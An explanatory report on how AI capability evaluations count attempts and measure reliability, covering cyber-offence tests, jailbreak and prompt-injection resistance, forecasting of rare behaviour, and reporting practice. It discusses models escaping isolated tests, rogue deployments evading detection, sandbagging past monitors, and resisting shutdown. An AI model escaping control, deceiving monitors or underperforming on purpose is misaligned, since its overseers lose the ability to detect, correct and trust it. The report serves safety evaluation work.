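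The agents' consistency is much less clear. OpenAI's figures resemble pass@1, except that researchers choose the tasks and can change their requests partway through. The figures therefore don't show whether agents always complete the same 46% of tasks or have nearly an even chance on each. The difference between monitoring and inference code suggests that some failures are predictable, but even the 79% figure for monitoring is an average over different tasks.

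A company could find out how often its current agent succeeds in real research work by saving the starting state of a random sample of delegated tasks and running the agent ten times on each without help. The researchers who requested the work would then judge the results. The sample would also show how many tasks nobody could complete, and how often the AI classifier agrees with the researchers. If most tasks had mixed results, choosing better among attempts could raise the success rate. If the agent failed the same tasks every time, the company would need a better model, clearer instructions or a person to do them.

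## Which threats need one success and which need reliability

An agent that fails half of its tasks is a poor substitute for an employee, but it may be good enough for a criminal who can run it a thousand times and needs only one success. Whether potential or reliable capability matters more depends on the threat model, a specific account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that evaluators name the actor, what that actor can already do, and which obstacle the AI model removes. It lists reliability among the things a model might add, along with speed, scale, concealment and expertise.

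### What a failed attempt costs

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divides an attacker's targets into two kinds. A "non-stateful" target can be reset or copied, like a program on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can make as many attempts on it as they can pay for, so pass@k is the natural measure. A "stateful" target retains the effects of earlier attempts, like a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. The paper assumes the attacker gets a single attempt at these targets, which makes pass@1 the natural measure.

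They give two more reasons why repeated attempts suit cybercrime. Success is usually obvious, because the attacker gains access or obtains hidden information. Success can also earn enough to cover a great many failures, since ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year.

The team tested how much a small amount of computing could improve an agent built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. With eight hours on one high-end processor, the team improved the agent's performance by more than 40% relative to the starting point, without help from a stronger model. Some of the methods they tested, such as extra attempts, work only if the target can be reset. Others, such as further training on practice problems, improve the agent before it meets the target. An attacker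 with one chance at a live system can therefore still benefit from practice beforehand, when failures have little consequence.

The number of steps that must succeed in a row also matters, in cybersecurity and elsewhere, as does whether a person can step in when something goes wrong. A person who notices an error early can save an attempt that would otherwise fail.

### A model of retries and detection

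Most real situations fall between unlimited retries and a single chance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure ends the effort with probability d, perhaps because a defender notices it and shuts the attacker out. Otherwise the attacker tries again.

An attempt fails without ending the effort with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). Success therefore comes on the first attempt with probability p, on the second with probability p × r, on the third with probability p × r², and so on. These add up to p/(1 − r), which gives:

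eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table compares an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts with one that succeeds on 90%. In the last two columns, the agent has to complete ten steps, each with that same success rate, and repeats only the step that failed.

| Chance that a failure ends the effort (d) | One step, p = 0.1 | One step, p = 0.9 | Ten steps, p = 0.1 | Ten steps, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
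| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 99.9% | 42% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 95% | 1 in 25 million | 58% |

If the agents can retry after every failure, both eventually succeed, but the weaker one takes nine times as many attempts. If half of all failures end the effort, the weaker agent usually fails to complete even one step and has almost no chance of completing ten.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of eventual success are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d. At d = 0.01, an agent that succeeds on 1% of its attempts has about an even chance of succeeding eventually. A defender who raises d from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the attacker's odds of eventual success tenfold, the same effect as cutting the agent's odds on each attempt tenfold.

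The model holds p and d constant, but in practice the attacker and the defender may both learn from failed attempts. It also treats every target as equally difficult. If an agent, like agent A in the earlier example, can always break into 10% of systems and never into the rest, retrying one system adds nothing. But an attacker who will accept any victim can try 20 different systems and has an 88% chance of getting into at least one. Consistent failure on most targets therefore protects a particular organisation much better than it protects all organisations as a group.

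### Where one success can be enough

The search for software flaws is the best-documented case where potential capability matters. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash machines over a network.

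The run that found this flaw cost under $50. But Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search better reflects what an attacker would have to spend. A failed run cost about $20 and did no damage, because the agent worked on a copy of the software with no internet connection. For the type of flaw the team concentrated on, an automatic tool could also separate real findings from false ones. All 112 flaws of this type that Anthropic found in the Firefox browser with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were real.

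*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024) makes a more general argument for looking at the best result, because one success proves that a model can do something, while any number of failures may only mean that the evaluators used it badly. The paper cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With a better scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it had several. Most of the improvement came from the scaffold, so an evaluator who had only added attempts to the original test might have missed it.

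An attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. How reliable an agent must be to do this depends on whether the attacker can test each component separately. Suppose an attack has four components and the agent gets each right 10% of the time. If the attacker can test each component and keep the ones that work, completing all four takes an average of 40 attempts. If the attacker can test only the finished attack, it takes an average of 10,000.

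An attacker preparing on their own computer can often test the parts of an attack separately. During an operation on someone else's network, a failed step may raise an alarm, and the attacker may not know whether it has. Wei and colleagues treat cybersecurity tasks as having perfect verifiers, which is true of a puzzle where the goal is to find hidden text but less true of an intrusion that has to stay secret. Potential capability is therefore more relevant to preparing an attack than to carrying one out against an alert defender. Evaluators try to measure this difference with the simulated networks described in the next section.

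Rare successes can also become common quickly. Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6's two successes were the kind of early warning discussed earlier.

Someone trying to get harmful material from a chatbot can also retry easily. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which an automated attacker called Shade tried to make the model misbehave in a range of scenarios. It gives both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. On biological and chemical topics, attempts rarely worked, and at least one worked in fewer than half of the scenarios. In areas including cybersecurity and influence operations, attempts also rarely worked, but with repeated tries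 the attacker succeeded in most scenarios.

A company that runs its own model can limit those retries by blocking users. If each request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards and users are never blocked, a persistent user will eventually succeed. If the company has a 5% chance of blocking the user after each failure, the formula gives a 17% chance of eventual success. However, a blocked user may be able to return with a new account. The company also can't block people who run a model on their own computers.

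### Where an agent has to keep working

For some threats, one success is not enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at that time, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it.

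In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now attributes this limit to a lack of strategic judgment and reliability. The difference between starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going fits the retry model. Starting one might take only one lapse in security, and an agent could have many chances to find it. Keeping it going requires the agents to avoid detection every day.

Running more copies of an agent makes it more likely that one finds a way to start an operation, but also that one exposes it. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of finding a way to start and a 0.1% chance per day of making a mistake that exposes the whole operation. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one finds a way to start is 99.4%. But the chance of staying hidden for 30 days falls from 97% with one copy to 5% with 100. These numbers are invented, and copies that share information would not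 fail independently, but the example shows why a large operation might need far more reliable agents than a small one.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its conclusion about early 2026 may not apply to current agents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that other developers' models have since escaped similar tests.

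Long projects without expert help are another case where reliability matters. CSIS describes a study in which people without expertise planned laboratory work with viruses. Those using a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as those using only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed work with several stages. A plan is easy to revise, whereas a failed laboratory step uses up time and materials, and a beginner may not recognise the failure. The trial does not rule out a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now old.

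Experts with a laboratory can tolerate a much lower success rate. CSIS also reports that researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 and found 16 that worked. A success rate of about 5% was enough because the team could test many candidates and tell which ones had succeeded. The same model could therefore be far more useful to a well-equipped team than to a beginner, who would need it to be right nearly every time.

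### AI research with and without people

Automated AI research is a concern because AI systems could speed up the development of more capable systems until people can no longer keep the process safe. Such research may require great reliability, because a research project has many dependent steps and often no quick test of success. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

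Later evidence supports METR's objection. METR estimated that by October Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI assistance (see the previous section). The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

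Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the rate of progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
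2. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. But the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If progress has sped up only 1.4 times, the first two steps give a productivity increase of about 2.6 to 3.2 times.

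A tenfold increase would also mean that choosing tasks, giving instructions, checking results and fixing mistakes took people no more than a tenth of the time the work used to take. At OpenAI in October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. If a person had to redo the other 54%, the speed-up on such tasks could not exceed 1.9 times. So a tenfold gain at Anthropic would require either that most failures take very little time to fix or that its agents are much more dependable than OpenAI's were. If neither is true, Cotra's estimate is too high.

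Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it. They contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The engineers' attention limits how fast this work can go. More reliable agents would raise that limit, but only agents that can find and correct their own mistakes would remove it. Research without people therefore requires reliability, but a dangerous acceleration could begin well before agents are that reliable.

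### When unreliability is the danger

An agent can also cause harm that nobody intends. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation and that a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They think an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

Improving an agent may not reduce accidents if people respond by checking its work less. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches 95% of them, so 0.5% of tasks cause harm. If a better agent makes such mistakes on only 1% of tasks but its users stop reviewing its work, 1% of tasks cause harm, twice as many as before. People would probably also give the better agent more tasks, and more important ones.

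Other industries set limits on rare, severe failures instead of relying on averages. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours and an industrial safety standard that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets the industrial standard through testing alone would take about 300,000 attempts in a row without a dangerous failure.

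Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a reliable agent is not necessarily safe, because it could consistently pursue the wrong goal. Greater reliability would reduce accidents, but it would also make an agent more useful to a criminal and more effective at pursuing any goals of its own that conflicted with its users' goals.

Widespread use makes even very rare behaviour likely to occur somewhere. The pass@k calculation applies to failures as well as successes, with k as the number of uses across all users. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 uses on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 100,000 uses is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or 63%. In a million uses, the chance is more than 99.99%. A developer who ran 1,000 tests before release would have a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour.

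### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from far fewer tests. The method starts with each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a safe response in testing may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method uses the ten highest in the test set to predict how high they will go in a larger set.

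The prediction relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q is 1 in 10,000 for n = 100 and 1 in 1,000 for n = 1,000. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 3/4. Under the power law, it would be 2.25 for n = 10,000 and about 1.69 for n = 100,000, so Q would be about 0.6% and 2%.

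To test the method, the team generated queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 3,000.

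Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the test queries. The team also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce harmful instructions, because many small probabilities add up.

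Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute but leaves out other texts that give the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. They correctly forecast whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

They also applied the method to misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for a Claude model, each giving it a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about what it would do. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when the misaligned answer had never been the more likely one in testing, which is when a forecast is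 most useful. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it would do as an agent.

In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Real users find new uses for a model, and attackers change their approach when it fails, so a forecast based on last month's queries could be far too low. The largest simulated deployments were also only about a thousand times the size of the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

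Several papers from 2026 build on this work or address the same problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* presents methods for finding rare outputs, estimating how often they occur, and studying what they have in common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* offers a more precise way to estimate the probability of an individual rare event, which could be an input to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* points out that OpenAI's method of simulating real use before release becomes imprecise when events are rare enough.

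*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested forecasts on 309 harmful requests, each in 25 paraphrases. Forecasts made from 30% of these queries closely matched the results on the other 70%. This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. A random split would also usually put different wordings of the same request in both groups.

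*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach from text to agents. The method divides the training tasks into a small set and a large one, and rewards an agent when its worst behaviour on the large set can be forecast from its behaviour on the small one. An agent trained this way could still fail badly, but its developer would have a better chance of knowing how badly before releasing it.

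## How tests for dangerous capabilities count attempts

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable or carry out serious harm. The evaluator decides how many attempts the model gets at each task, how much computing power it may use, and how to combine the results. These decisions can determine whether a model reaches the threshold at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards.

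### One attempt or several

OpenAI's 2025 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, gave pass@12 for capture-the-flag security exercises but often pass@1 for tasks related to AI self-improvement. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at every task has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@12 of 72%. The same success rate per attempt could therefore look worrying in one part of a card and harmless in another.

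*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for giving models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Researchers can often try several times or pick the best of several outputs, so a single attempt understates how useful a model would be to them. Google DeepMind had also used single attempts, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It then recalculated the score to allow multiple attempts and got about 0.72. The higher score is realistic only if researchers can easily tell which attempt is best.

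Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at these tasks and count one success as a pass. It reasoned that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved to succeed much more often, which is the early-warning argument for pass@k discussed earlier. Ten attempts are rather few for this purpose, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing all ten. It takes 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

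The companies also cited inconsistency as evidence that models were safe. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities relating to biological, chemical and similar weapons because it did not "consistently or completely" help users through the most difficult stages. Anthropic said a model would probably need to succeed consistently at one kind of security exercise before it could give meaningful help with real attacks. Both arguments depend on how reliably a model succeeds, which pass@10 and pass@12 do not measure.

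Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies rarely explained which results would have changed their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level security exercises. OpenAI concluded that its models' success on such exercises was not enough to make them dangerous, but did not say what score would be.

### Attempts and thresholds in OpenAI's 2026 cards

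OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts attempts in more than one way to measure how well the model resists misuse. For a fixed collection of jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the share that the model refused, which is an average over single attempts. For automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers, it sets a budget of n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it stays safe in all n. The resulting success rate is the defender's pass^n, which equals 1 minus the attacker's pass@n. This measure is more relevant to misuse because an attacker may need only one unsafe answer.

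The card also covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document to redirect an agent that reads it. OpenAI reports that the average share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 98% chance of at least one success before the improvement and a 19% chance after it. With 330 tries, the chance against the improved model would be 50%.

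OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs by comparing its capabilities with the High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used for these decisions from those that are only informational. It has separate groups of evaluations for High in biology, Critical in biology, Critical in cybersecurity, and High in AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra as High for self-improvement.

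The definition of Critical does not include a success rate. In cybersecurity, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. The word "can" leaves open whether one success in a hundred attempts would be enough.

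Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule out Critical capability, and the published card confirmed that the model met the threshold. Evaluators trying to determine whether they can rule out a capability have a reason to use a large k, because even one genuine success shows that they can't.

### Three successes in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes how many attempts models make to attack its simulated computer networks and how many succeed. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to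 complete the attack, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

Three successes in ten attempts prove that the model can complete the whole attack in this environment without help, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, someone who made ten attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success, and at the upper end they would be almost certain of one. Over the same interval, the chance of three successes in a row ranges from nearly zero to a little over a quarter.

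The three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. If every step had carried the same risk of a fatal error, a 30% success rate would imply that the model got about 96% of steps right, and the failed attempts would have averaged about 12 steps rather than 18. Some of them probably ended because the model ran out of tokens, not because it had made a fatal mistake.

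AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. Some of the seven failed attempts might have succeeded with a larger budget. The limit also affects comparisons with older models. Claude Opus 4.5 and two others had 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens, but only five with up to 100 million. A model with a 20% success rate at 100 million tokens would fail all five attempts 33% of the time.

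The test was also easier than most real attacks. The model started with access to the network, there were no active defenders, and actions that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. In the retry model from the previous section, d was therefore zero, because no failed step could end the effort. The results don't show how often Mythos Preview would succeed against active defenders.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested later, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This is double the earlier version's success rate, but with so few attempts the difference could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, gives a p-value of 0.37, well above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which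 the earlier version had never done. The results on both networks together are stronger evidence of improvement than the results on The Last Ones alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same number as the first version of Mythos Preview. There were two versions of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI says partly explains why people disagreed over whether it was much better than GPT-5.5. Those who thought the models were similar were often looking at results for the earlier version.

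### Budgets that understate what a model can do

AISI estimates time horizons for security work from a separate set of shorter tasks. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, fewer than models could use, so that it can compare old and new models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

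AISI acknowledges that its token limit and simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Six of the tasks take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the limit and the sixth every time without it.

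A low token budget is reasonable for tracking a trend, since the same limit applies to every model, but it is a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous capability, because an attacker can buy more tokens. A developer who used a time horizon measured on a low budget as a safety limit would underestimate the model.

### Every attempt succeeds

By December 2026, models succeeded consistently on a much harder network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulation with stronger security and no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 attempts that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The table gives the exact 95% interval for each success rate.

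| Network | Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

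GPT-6 Astra has 11 attempts because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). If AISI had counted that attempt as a failure, the interval would have started at 62% instead of 72%. Leaving it out is reasonable if the model did not cause the fault, but readers can't judge that unless they know about the attempt.

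Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliable capability on this network, but much weaker evidence of it on other networks. AISI also switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so the results do not show what members of the public could do with the models.

Tests of separate skills gave little sign of how much GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would differ on a long task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports average success rates on individual challenges. In simulated network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, a long task that requires a model to combine many such skills, GPT-6 Astra always succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two sets of tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, so length alone may not explain the larger gap on Zero Energy.

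Irregular found that Astra evaded detection 52% of the time and Sol 51%. If an operation required five evasions, each with an independent 52% chance of success, it would stay hidden only 4% of the time. Irregular also found that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy follows many good security practices, so the two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened".

The counts don't distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's successes and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. The headline's five hours come from one attempt, which took about a third as long as the median. Reporting a fast attempt as typical exaggerates speed, just as presenting pass@12 as pass@1 would exaggerate success. Constantin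 also reports a misconfiguration in the tests, which is another reason to want results from more than one network.

### A better scaffold can matter more than more attempts

In September 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published the Cyber Weapon Index, a ranking of 18 American and Chinese models. Half of each model's score depended on how well it found flaws in software, and half on how far it got through an intrusion into a defended network. Each model had a computer to work from but no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Mythos came first with 80, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. When Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a harness (another word for a scaffold), the model rivalled Mythos.

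More attempts without the better scaffold might never have revealed this, as with GPT-4 Turbo in the software-flaw test described earlier. Measured reliability also depends on elicitation, since the harness helped the model stay on task and recover from failures.

The result does not show that Sonnet 5 is as capable as Mythos, which earned its score without a harness and might pull ahead again with one. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it released the index alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks. But other evaluators have seen similar effects. Stein-Perlman notes that on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the previous version, Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, but the gap between the two evaluators'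 scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models.

Refusals can also distort the results. One model in Booz Allen's tests declined a task because it had no credentials, but a version of the same model tuned for security work carried it out. An evaluator who counted the refusal as an ordinary failure would have mistaken the model's unwillingness to do the task for an inability to do it.

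### Limited capability as an argument for low risk

Developers use capability tests to argue that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes this among several arguments about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed). It also argues that severe misalignment is unlikely and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm.

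In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied mostly on the first argument. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

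The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

A safety argument that depends on limited capability can weaken quickly as models become more reliable. Suppose a covert operation takes 20 actions, any of which could expose it. A model that gets each action past its monitors 80% of the time would finish undetected about 1% of the time. At 95% per action it would succeed 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. Success would go from very unlikely to likely without the model learning anything new. Even a 1% chance is reassuring only if someone notices the failed attempts and acts on them, because a company may run a model millions of times.

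Evaluators are also finding it harder to show a model's limits. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model did too well for the tests to give one, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate research projects lasting several weeks, because it had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success. That judgment would no longer hold once a model rarely made such mistakes or could correct them. By November, Kinniment and colleagues were warning that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

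A failed attempt is evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed. In tests where OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. More attempts would not solve this problem, because a model that was holding back could fail all of them. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

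If limited capability stops being a convincing argument, developers will have to rely on alignment and safeguards, the parts of Anthropic's case that METR found less persuasive.

### What a report should disclose

The most useful numbers in a report on dangerous capabilities are n, the number of attempts at each task, and c, the number of successes. In the earlier example of three successes in ten attempts, pass@5 was 92% and pass^2 was 7%, so a developer could make the same results look alarming or reassuring by publishing only one of them. With n and c for every task, readers can calculate whichever measure they need and see how uncertain it is. The counts should include attempts that ended in a refusal or a technical fault, and the report should explain how the evaluator treated them.

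If the report has a headline score, it should also give k and the reason for choosing it. Evaluators should set k before they see the results, based on how many attempts the person or agent in the threat model could make.

The budget and scaffold determine what counts as an attempt, so a report should give the token and time limits, the tools available, the exact model version and whether the safeguards were on. AISI's observation that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens is especially helpful, because it shows that the measured success rate is probably too low.

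When a score counts the best of several attempts, it matters how the best one is chosen. Evaluators can always use a hidden answer key to identify a success, but a real user may have no comparable way to check. A report that relies on such a key should explain why the people in its threat model could recognise success equally well.

The reported cost of a success should include the cost of failed attempts, as Anthropic's figure for its whole search of the OpenBSD operating system did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt at Zero Energy, so its typical cost per success was the same as its typical cost per attempt. A model that succeeded 10% of the time at the same price per attempt would cost ten times as much per success.

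Developers should also follow Stein-Perlman's suggestion and explain what results would change their conclusions. Some evidence will remain confidential. After Anthropic redacted parts of the October assessment of its AI research, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Developers should rarely need to withhold the numbers of attempts and successes, because these reveal little about how a company built its model or how an attack works.
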